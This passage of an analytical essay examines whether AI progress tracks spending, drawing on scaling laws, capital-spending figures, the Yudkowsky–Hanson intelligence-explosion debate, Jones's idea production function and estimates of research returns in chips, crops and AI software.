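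These delays depend heavily on the assumption about research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes the staff keeps growing about 1.6-fold a year, and AI researchers could multiply much faster. So the forecast is best read as what happens if money can produce new insights only by buying more computing power. In that case, the spending claim holds in the sense that progress closely follows spending, including when spending slows.

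### Whether each step is worth its price

Altman's rule that intelligence equals the logarithm of resources fits these measurements if one chooses the right scale for intelligence. If each step in intelligence removes the same percentage of the loss above the floor, then under a power law every step requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The same is true if each step doubles the time horizon. To keep taking equal steps at a steady pace, a company needs its spending to grow exponentially, or its chips or algorithms to improve exponentially. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord concludes that gains from compute alone can't continue indefinitely, and adds that the growth in inputs may be hiding basic faults in how models learn.

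How good the returns to spending look depends on how progress is measured. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam distinguishes power-law returns, where each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor, from logarithmic returns, where each doubling adds only the same fixed amount. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. By that standard, returns are fairly good for the time horizon, which has an exponent of about 0.45, and very poor for the loss.

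Altman expects the value of each step to grow faster than its cost. By the time-horizon estimate, ten times the compute lets a model do tasks 2.8 times as long if methods stay fixed. If a task's value were proportional to its length, the company would pay ten times as much for 2.8 times the value. To match the cost, value has to rise roughly as the 2.2 power of task length. It might rise that fast, since an AI that can run a month-long project may replace a hire, while one limited to day-long projects needs constant supervision, but nobody seems to have measured it.

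There is better support from an argument that Epoch AI calls "train once, deploy many". A company pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Suppose that running twice as many copies produces twice the output. Suppose also that training and inference can substitute for each other, so that ten times the training compute lets a company get the same result from 10^c times less inference. Together these imply that

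output ∝ I × T^c

where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Epoch AI's earlier work put c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, a company that doubles its chips, and uses them both to train a better model and to run more of it, gets 2 × 2 = 4 times the output. Human labour has no equivalent, because educating one person more doesn't improve all the others.

Any c above zero gives increasing returns. Even with Ord's unfavourable ratio for reinforcement learning, where ten times the training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of about three, c is about 0.5, and doubling both training and inference compute gives about 2.8 times the output. Returns can therefore be poor on a benchmark and still rise for the business as a whole. The main limits are that training and inference can substitute for each other over only a few orders of magnitude, and that producing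 more output may lower its price.

The argument is also more about how much work models can do than how difficult that work is. A company could quadruple the amount of software its models write without getting them any closer to a result that no number of copies of them can reach. The argument is a good reason to think continued investment can pay for itself, but a weaker reason to think it leads to superintelligence.

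Sales offer some support for Altman. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in Hindustan Times' *The new maths* that even $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 wouldn't give the company enough capacity to meet customer demand, and that he expected the same in 2027. Customers evidently find today's models worth paying for. But a seller of computing capacity has reason to call demand strong, and current demand can't show that the next step will be worth ten times as much as the last.

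### What companies are spending, and what could stop them

Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, and the companies forecast $801 billion for 2026. These figures come from work by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, described in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). The spending equaled 69% of the companies' combined operating cash flow in 2025 and should reach 113% in 2026, so as a group they will have to borrow or draw on savings. Oracle's spending will exceed its operating cash flow by 138% and Amazon's by 36%, while Alphabet and Microsoft can still just cover their spending from operating cash flow.

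The five companies have also promised more than $3 trillion in future payments, according to a Bloomberg count reported in IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. The total is a poor guide to next year's compute, because some contracts run for 30 years and some of the money goes to things other than data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware. But it shows that the companies would find it hard to stop spending quickly.

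The five companies could conceivably double their spending once or twice more, but if they kept doubling it every year, it would pass $6 trillion in 2029, about a fifth of the present US economy. Van Nieuwerburgh instead expects US spending on the AI buildout to average 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, which at the economy's present size is a little over $1 trillion a year. That would still be the largest investment boom in any single sector, exceeding the railway boom of the late nineteenth century, which averaged 2.2%. Yet it leaves little room for budgets to keep growing as fast as they have in recent years.

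Physical supplies are also tight. InfoCom's *Η επενδυτική κούρσα στην AI ξεπερνά το ένα τρισ. δολάρια* (2026) describes strained US electricity grids and memory makers that now favour chips for AI systems, leaving less for phones and cars. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back growth.

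Doubling in five years is growth of about 15% a year, whereas AI computing capacity has lately grown about fourfold a year. More efficient chips can make up part of the difference, but to make up all of it they would have to improve far faster than they ever have. If budgets and power both grow more slowly, more of the growth in effective compute will have to come from better algorithms, and the pace of that progress depends on how readily research effort produces new ideas.

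## How economists model the production of ideas

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats how fast an AI could improve itself as a question about returns on investment. An AI uses its thinking to produce a larger, faster or better-designed AI, which then does more thinking. The outcome depends on how much each round yields, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment.

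He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1. Enrico Fermi's team reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, k is about 2.3.

An AI with k well below 1 would soon almost stop improving. Suppose its work on itself brings only logarithmic gains, so that 1,000 units of work improve it by 6.91 units. Putting those 6.91 units back into the work raises the total gain to just 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI grows as the world economy does, at a steady compound rate and with contributions from everywhere. If k is far above 1 and reinvestment is quick, a single AI could far surpass all others within months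 or less. Yudkowsky thinks the last outcome is most likely.

### The arguments from evolution and computing

His main evidence is the evolution of the human brain. If better brains had become steeply harder to find, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By the dates he uses, it took about 1.8 million years, compared with 3.2 million for the earlier one. He also points out that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient brain design would have allowed the brain to shrink and save energy. Instead, it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

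Evolution might have managed this only because selection on brains became much stronger than before, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answers that a mutation with a fitness advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population, so if the gain from each mutation had dwindled, most would have disappeared and progress would have stalled. This is decent evidence that there was no barrier on the way to human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence beyond the human level, for which there are no fossils. Even for the fossils we have, nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence.

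Yudkowsky's second argument concerns computer chips. Computing speed doubled about every 18 months while the engineers' brains stayed the same speed. If the researchers ran on the computers they were designing, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and the infinite series would finish in 36 months. He calls this the naive version and doesn't believe the number, but he does think that researchers who could speed themselves up should improve chips faster than the historical trend.

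Yudkowsky's own list of evidence reveals a gap in the calculation, though. Intel, the chip maker, spent exponentially more on research to keep the doublings coming, so a fixed number of engineers would probably have fallen behind. Other items on the list conflict too. A fixed chess program gains rating points only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. Yet better algorithms let Deep Rybka 3 outrate Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, by about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky concludes that no single curve covers all these cases and that people need a causal model of how effort turns into results.

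### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about this for years, beginning on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson agrees that machine intelligence could greatly speed up economic growth, but doubts that one small project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. According to Kaj Sotala's summary, published with Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson gave this less than a 1% chance and Yudkowsky more than 10%.

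Hanson's central argument is that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Big ideas are rare and usually need many small ones to work. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gives the example of locomotives. Their best performance rose fairly smoothly, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, he imagines somebody in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry by himself. Industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expects superintelligence to require the same.

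He also explains human evolution differently, arguing that people overtook chimpanzees mainly because language and culture let them accumulate and share discoveries, which needed only modest changes to the brain. If so, the enormous gap between what humans and chimpanzees achieve doesn't measure the returns on better brains.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen of Hanson's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. Among them are that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics, but he agreed with a reader that the studies Hanson cites are weaker evidence than Hanson's wording suggests.

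Hanson's record since then is mixed. He thought the overall design of an AI system matters little, whereas Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to one design change, the transformer. His 2019 view that human-level AI was at least a century away also looks badly wrong. But he expected superintelligence to get its abilities mainly from huge amounts of content and computing resources, which is a fair description of how companies build large language models. The transformer also spread across the whole industry, as he would have predicted.

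The claim that spending more money produces more insight depends little on whether one company or a thousand spend it. Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about method matters more. Hanson wants to rely on concepts that growth economists have already tested on real economies. Yudkowsky replies that a trend measured while human minds stayed the same may not hold once the minds doing the research improve. A model from growth economics partly satisfies both, because it treats research effort as a separate variable, so one can ask what happens when technology feeds back into effort.

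### Jones's law of motion

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists have since applied it to chips, farming and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho explain in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). It is an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress:

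growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

- A is the level of technology. For AI software, it can stand for how much research work a chip does in an hour.
- E is research effort, the combined input of researchers and what they work with.
- λ, the duplication parameter, determines how much faster progress goes when effort rises. At λ = 1, twice the effort doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, because parallel researchers partly repeat each other's work.
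- β, the difficulty parameter, determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once technology has doubled.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

In this notation, Aschenbrenner's forecast that a millionfold increase in effort would make progress ten times faster implies a λ of about 0.17, since a million to the power of one-sixth is ten. This value accounts for both duplicated work and the shortage of experiment compute.

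In an earlier model by Paul Romer, β is 0 and λ is 1, so ideas never get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever. With any β above 0, a constant workforce produces slower and slower growth. If β is 1 and the first doubling of technology takes a year, the next three take two, four and eight years.

Steady progress therefore needs growing effort, and the equation tells us how much. The growth rate of A stays constant only if A^(−β) · E^λ stays constant. The first factor shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology, and the second grows at λ times the growth rate of effort. For the two to cancel out,

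β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of E)

and so

(growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E) = λ/β = r

This ratio, r, measures the returns to research. If r is 0.5, technology grows 4% a year when research effort grows 8% a year. Equivalently, r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done improves the technology fourfold.

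### When AI does all the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each chip does an amount of research work proportional to A, so total effort is proportional to A as well. Replacing E with A, and folding the number of chips into θ, gives

growth rate of A = θ · A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as technology improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r is λ divided by β, the dividing line is r = 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". "Foom" is a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps speeding up AI progress.

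Take λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so that r is 1.25. Each doubling of A takes 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much research work as the one before. But the AI researchers now get twice as much done, so the time needed changes by a factor of 1.74/2, which is 0.87. With β = 1.25, r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes 2.38 times as much work, and twice the output isn't enough to compensate, so it takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes one year, the totals are:

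| Total improvement in A | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 32-fold | 3.9 years | 5 years | 7.3 years |
| 1,024-fold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| About a millionfold | 7.2 years | 20 years | 164 years |

The columns stay fairly close for the first few doublings. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to take off, with only a narrow range in between, and the model gives the same result over a long enough run. But if r is only slightly above 1, observers might take years to notice the acceleration. Its sharpness depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

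A value below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress either. Suppose that automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight. With r = 0.8, progress gradually slows from then on, but it stays above its old pace until technology has improved 10,000-fold. With r = 0.5, it falls back to the old pace after only a tenfold improvement. (In general the improvement is J^(r/(1−r)), where J is the jump in effort.)

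The accelerating case can't continue forever. Its doubling times add up to 7.7 years even with infinitely many doublings, so the equation implies infinitely good technology within eight years. The twentieth doubling would take 26 days and the fortieth less than two, and in that time the AI would have to think of the improvement, test it and put it to use. Software on fixed chips also has a limit, because any task takes some minimum number of operations. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, is a small example. When run on its own code, it gets a little faster once, and running it again brings no further improvement. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI's changes to its own code will reach a ceiling, but expects it to be capable of much else by then. In the model, β would rise as the software neared the ceiling. The distance to the ceiling matters a great deal, since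 even if the acceleration stopped after ten doublings, the software would become a thousand times as efficient in under six years.

Yudkowsky's two arguments look weaker in these terms. His 36-month calculation is the case where β is zero and chips never get harder to improve. If β were 0.8 and the first doubling still took 18 months, the whole series would take nearly twelve years. His argument from evolution is that fossils show intelligence rising at least in proportion to accumulated selection, though he allows that the returns may have been strictly proportional. That would mean r = 1, which gives steady exponential growth and no explosion. Chips may support him better. He notes that computing power doubled in less time than Intel's research investment did, which would mean an r above 1 if that investment is a fair measure of effort.

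The threshold at r = 1 also depends on what A measures. It applies when A is the amount of research work a chip can do, because that is what feeds back into research effort. If training efficiency improves fourfold whenever the work per chip doubles, measuring it instead gives an r twice as high from the same history. An r of 1.5 for training efficiency would then mean 0.75 for the feedback loop, so progress would fizzle out. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about some of its own estimates.

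### The price of the next idea

In this model, research effort always produces some progress, however advanced technology already is, but the amount of effort required depends on λ and β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the tenth doubling takes 147 times as much research work as the first, and with β = 1.25 it takes about 2,400 times as much. A company that uses human researchers has to pay for that whole increase. If AI does the work, each chip also gets more done as the software improves, so the tenth doubling takes 0.3 times as much chip time as the first when β is 0.8, and about 4.8 times as much when β is 1.25.

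So far the number of chips has been fixed, but a company with money can buy more. If the stock of chips grows steadily, research effort grows at the rate of chips plus the rate of software. Putting that into the steady-growth condition gives

growth rate of A = r/(1 − r) × (growth rate of chips)

for any r below 1. With r = 0.8 the multiplier is 4, so a stock of chips that doubles every four years would keep software efficiency doubling every year. With r = 0.5, software would improve only as fast as the chips accumulate. This is probably the nearest the theory comes to the claim that capability becomes a question of spending. Below the threshold, progress follows the money at a fixed multiple, and it slows if the purchases of chips slow. Above the threshold, software can accelerate for a while with no new chips at all.

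The feedback is stronger still if the whole economy can build researchers. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy gives an example in which each step of growth lets the economy build ten times as many robot inventors, while the next step needs only twice as many. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious in their review of the economics, concluding that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself.

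Unlike the Median Group's count, a model like this has no list of missing breakthroughs. It treats progress as a smooth flow that effort speeds up, so it can't represent a field that is stuck until somebody has one particular idea. Erdil and colleagues partly deal with this by allowing for sudden jumps in their statistical work. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, improved in small steps for years and then jumped ahead in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. An average over many such jumps may still follow Jones's law. But if superintelligence needs only one or two big ideas beyond today's methods, an average is a poor guide to when those ideas will arrive.

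### What the model leaves out

The equation lets A rise without limit, so anyone who uses it has to add the ceiling on efficiency separately. It also reduces all research effort to a single number, which hides differences between researchers. Yudkowsky thinks that faster or larger minds are worth more than additional ones, and that better-designed minds are worth most, since no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. Speed is the easiest to put into the equation. With λ = 0.5, having ten times as many researchers makes progress about 3.2 times as fast, while running all research, including experiments, ten times as fast makes progress ten times as fast. Quality is harder to include, because a better mind might have ideas that no number of ordinary minds would reach. Hanson's model of a machine economy counts copies of human-level minds, but he commented on a draft of Yudkowsky's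 paper that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it is negligible.

Doubling a research budget can buy less than twice the research effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that the next person a company hires may be less productive than its average researcher, and that heavy spending can push up the price of research inputs. AI systems that do research avoid the hiring problem because every copy is as able as the original.

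Research also needs compute for experiments, not just labour. Epoch AI warns that this simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software doesn't much reduce the compute that experiments need. Someone must also have a reason to pay for the research. Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* describes a rival theory, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which companies invest in an innovation only if a patent or secrecy protects it for long enough to recover the cost. If new ideas made old ones obsolete within weeks, few companies would fund research, however cheap it was.

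Even where the model fits, its inputs are hard to measure. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated research productivity in several industries, considered using the price of light, which has a long historical record. They gave up because they couldn't work out whose research to count. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and each came from a different line of work. AI software has the same problem. Academic researchers, chip designers and the people who write training data may all contribute to its progress, along with the staff of AI companies, and an estimate of r depends on which of them E includes.

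## Evidence from research outside AI

Other fields have kept records of research spending and results for decades, which makes it possible to check how progress responded as effort grew. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known attempt. They define research productivity as the growth rate that each researcher produces:

research productivity = (growth rate of A) / (effective number of researchers)

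If 100 researchers raise crop yields 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 researchers to do the same, research productivity has halved. In Romer's model, research productivity would stay constant.

The effective number of researchers here is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wage of highly educated workers. This is how many researchers the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment and materials. Dividing by wages also avoids overstating a hiring boom, because less able recruits earn less and so add less to the total.

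### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace gives 21.5 doublings from 1971 to 2014, or roughly a three-millionfold increase. Bloom and colleagues treat the pace as constant, at a continuously compounded 35% a year. Over the same period, the chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold. It therefore took 18 times as much research to sustain the same rate of improvement, which means that research productivity halved about every ten years.

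If the increase is spread evenly, each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. Spending rose even more, because researchers' wages also rose.

Yet the same numbers imply very good returns. Research effort doubled about 4.2 times while transistor counts doubled 21.5 times, so transistor counts grew more than 30-fold, on average, each time research effort doubled. This puts r, the returns to research, at about 5, and β at about 0.2 if λ is 1. An r of 5 is far above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration, although a chip with twice the transistors doesn't necessarily do twice the research.

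The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. If only Intel's is, productivity fell 347-fold, largely because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The narrowest count for the whole industry gives an eightfold fall. r is about 2.5 with the Intel count and 7 with the industry count, so it is well above 1 even with Intel's own budget, which Yudkowsky used for his comparison. Ideas from other fields can't explain the fall, since uncounted outside help would make chip researchers look more productive. Missing data on early research could exaggerate the fall, so Bloom and colleagues included companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild.

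They think companies kept paying for research because so many industries wanted better chips. On this account, research productivity fell quickly because effort grew quickly, even though each improvement made the next only slightly harder.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Nothing else in the study had returns like those of chips. In this table of figures from the 2017 working paper, r is 1/β, which assumes that λ is 1:

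| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 |
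| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The table covers only research on seeds. If research on pests and weeds is included, research productivity falls by less for corn, 12-fold, and rises by 1.3% a year for cotton, the main exception to the pattern.

US research productivity fell 41-fold, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold without speeding up growth, which itself fell by less than half. To keep the same growth rate, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years. Each technology may run into diminishing returns while new ones replace it, as electricity followed steam, but the economy-wide decline shows that this replacement hasn't been enough to keep research productivity steady. Counting researchers worldwide gives a decline that is about as large or larger, according to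 the online appendix by Bloom and colleagues (2019).

In medicine, the number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year shows little trend, while research effort rose ninefold from 1970. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then recovered somewhat, for an overall fall of fivefold. Drug counts treat minor and major drugs alike, so years of life saved provide a second measure. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 this had fallen to just over one. It had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. The size of the decline also depends on how effort is measured. When all cancer publications are counted instead of trials alone, research productivity fell only 1.2-fold from 1975 to 2006.

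The pattern also holds for most publicly traded companies. Böeing and Hünermund applied the method outside the United States in a 2020 follow-up, cited by Nintil, and found a similar result.

### Harder problems or duplicated work

Dividing one growth rate by another gives r but can't separate λ from β. An r of 0.5 could mean that λ is 1 and β is 2, or that λ is 0.2 and β is 0.4. The difference doesn't matter when effort rises slowly and steadily, but a sudden tenfold rise speeds up progress tenfold in the first case and only 1.6-fold in the second.

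Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for simplicity. They expect duplication to be a bigger problem when research doubles within a year than over decades. A surge of AI researchers would be an extreme case of such rapid growth.

Two meta-analyses estimate the effects separately. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, corrects for journals' preference for striking findings, and examines why the studies disagree. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) examines how existing knowledge affects the production of more, and *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2018) examines the effect of adding research resources. Erdil and colleagues summarize the findings as weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas and fairly strong diminishing returns to more effort, which means a small β and a λ well below 1 in Jones's equation.

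A small β looks inconsistent with the 3.4 in the table, but much of the gap could come from λ. If r for the US economy is 0.3 and λ is really 0.2, then β is only about 0.7. The meta-analyses don't show whether r is above 1, because r is the ratio of two small and uncertain numbers. If λ is 0.3, for example, r is 1.5 when β is 0.2 and 0.75 when β is 0.4. The meta-analyses are more useful as a warning that a sudden tenfold increase in researchers would probably speed up progress much less than tenfold. Even that could be too pessimistic, since Erdil and colleagues point out that a poor measure of research effort can make progress look less responsive to effort than it is.

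### The case that ideas are as easy to find as ever

Some economists think this literature points to the wrong cause. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) question whether research productivity is falling 8–10% a year at private companies. If it were, managers should have noticed and cut research, but companies have been expanding it.

One study used US Census Bureau records on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. Up to 1991, a company with twice the R&D of a similar one had about 0.7% higher productivity the following year. By 2008–2018, the difference was about 1.3%. Assuming research loses 15% of its value each year, the annual return on an extra dollar of accumulated research rose from 8.8 cents to 23.5 cents.

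A return that high needs explaining, because companies should keep investing in research until its return falls to its cost. Interest rates and the after-tax price of research both fell, so Ando and colleagues conclude by elimination that research now loses its value faster as rivals' products replace it. They support this by measuring how much companies cut their own R&D when rivals spend more. The estimated loss of value rose from about 12% a year to 32%, which would shorten the average life of an innovation from eight years to about three. Their example is VisiCalc, a 1979 spreadsheet program that attracted more than 18 competitors and lost its lead soon after Lotus released a better one in 1983.

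If they are right, companies find ideas more easily than before, but much of the gain goes into replacing each other's products. The weakness is that they measure productivity from revenue. A company that takes customers from a rival can look more productive even if the economy has gained very little, so higher returns to the company don't establish that ideas have become easier to find.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) partly avoid that problem by counting patents. They matched US patents to companies of every size and industry and found that patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose about 1.5-fold between the late 1970s and the 2010s. Among publicly traded companies alone, the ratio fell, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73% to 12%, where breakthrough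 patents are the 5% whose text differs most from earlier patents and resembles later ones. This drop is also a reason for caution about Ando and colleagues' results, which cover only manufacturing.

A 10% increase in a company's R&D spending came with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more in the 2010s. Both figures show diminishing returns to a company's own spending, but those returns have improved. Patents also remained at least as closely tied to growth in sales per worker. But the part of growth that all companies share weakened after the early 2000s, and Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be gaining less from one another's ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* offers a related explanation, that ideas may have become harder to sell.

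### How the same record supports both readings

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of an idea. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 patents a year. That adds 10% a year to a stock of 1,000 patents, but only 1% to a stock of 10,000. Research productivity hasn't changed by Fort and colleagues' measure, but it has fallen tenfold by Bloom and colleagues' measure, which defines an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

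Fort and colleagues accept that more patents don't guarantee faster growth in the total stock of patents, but they report that the US stock has been growing faster since the 1970s. The dispute is then about how much a typical patent is worth, and patents are not a standard unit of progress. Flat growth despite rising research could mean that each percentage point of progress takes more work. It could also mean that companies make as much progress as ever but cancel out more of each other's gains.

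But displacement can't account for the physical measures. A chip's transistor count doesn't depend on who sells it, and the same is true of bushels of corn per acre. Ando and colleagues accept that narrow fields can become "fished out", and give transistor counts as an example. At most, competition may have raised the chip industry's spending, if several companies each paid to make the same advance.

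AI progress can be measured in physical quantities or in revenue. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance is a physical quantity, so Bloom and colleagues' reading is more relevant to technical progress. But a company can lose revenue within months if a rival's next model takes its customers. AI could therefore improve quickly while the companies that pay for the improvement struggle to earn their money back.

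### What carries over to AI

Chips are probably the best historical precedent for the view that capability becomes a matter of spending. The industry kept up exponential progress for more than four decades by spending more and more on research, without knowing in 1971 which ideas it would need. But every doubling took more research than the last, and the industry could pay for it only because demand also grew. Chips are also a favourable example. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the speed of airplanes may be a case where β is large, and there the same increase in research effort would produce much less progress.

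The biggest difference is how fast the supply of researchers can grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that worldwide research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. AI's faster growth has little effect while AI does a small share of research, but a very large effect once AI contributes about as much as humans do.

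With the US economy's β of 3.4, each doubling of productivity takes roughly ten times as much research as the one before. A research workforce that grows 5% a year needs about 47 years to become ten times as large. If AI research labour grew tenfold every year, it would need only one year. The steep rise in difficulty has held back human research partly because the number of human researchers grows so slowly.

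This arithmetic assumes that λ is 1, and the meta-analyses suggest it is much lower. It also counts only labour as research effort. The 18-fold rise behind Moore's law was in R&D budgets, which paid for laboratory equipment and materials as well as salaries. Multiplying the number of AI researchers without a similar increase in the resources they work with would repeat only part of what the chip industry did.

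## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

AI software lacks the long records that exist for chips and corn, but researchers have tried to estimate r for it since 2024. Erdil and colleagues made the first systematic attempt. Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish, because its developers publish its playing strength over time and the number of tests they run each day on proposed changes.

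Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests. They measured progress by converting playing strength into compute, with a gain of about 99 rating points equal to doubling the computer's speed. They then fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements from 2013 to 2024, allowing for sudden jumps. The fit gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r was about 0.83. Doubling the number of tests made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The standard error on r was 0.15, which is consistent with values from roughly 0.53 to 1.12.

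Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55% a year) by that of the number of tests (23%) would give an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. This shortcut works only once both growth rates have become steady. If r is 0.83, tests that grow 23% a year can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, so Stockfish's faster improvement could not have lasted. Several of the later estimates for AI use the same shortcut.

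The chess data also offer some evidence that effort drives progress. If testing had no effect, a pattern this strong would turn up by chance about 4 times in 1,000. For the productivity of the whole US economy, the equivalent figure is 13 in 100, too high to rule out chance. In the US data, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 66 years of data are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Even in chess, developers may run more tests when they already have promising ideas, in which case the prospect of progress is partly driving effort.

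For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who published on each subject. They started with a deliberately vague guess about r, centred on 1 and ranging from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it using the average rate for each kind of software.

| Software | Efficiency doubled every | r | 90% interval |
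|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central values are above 1, but only the logic solvers' interval is entirely above 1, and those programs have little in common with language models. The image-recognition figure measures the cost of training rather than the cost of running AI researchers. Epoch AI, where all three authors worked, gave the most weight to the chess estimate and concluded that the data were not strong evidence for a software intelligence explosion.

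The chess result still supports the view that money can buy progress. Its r of 0.83 is well above the 0.3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy. If AI did all the research, software efficiency could grow almost five times as fast as the stock of chips, according to the formula for a growing stock.

### Adding what efficiency leaves out

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from these estimates but think they miss much of what makes software better. They collected rates of improvement from several fields. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. It halved every 4 to 6 months for translation and about every 8 months for language models. The cost of running a language model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months, though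 some of the decline came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running language models.

They then compared software's growth with the growth of research effort. Besides the value of 1.4 for image recognition, they made a rough calculation for algorithms of every kind. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. These rates give an r of about 4, which they advise readers to treat especially cautiously.

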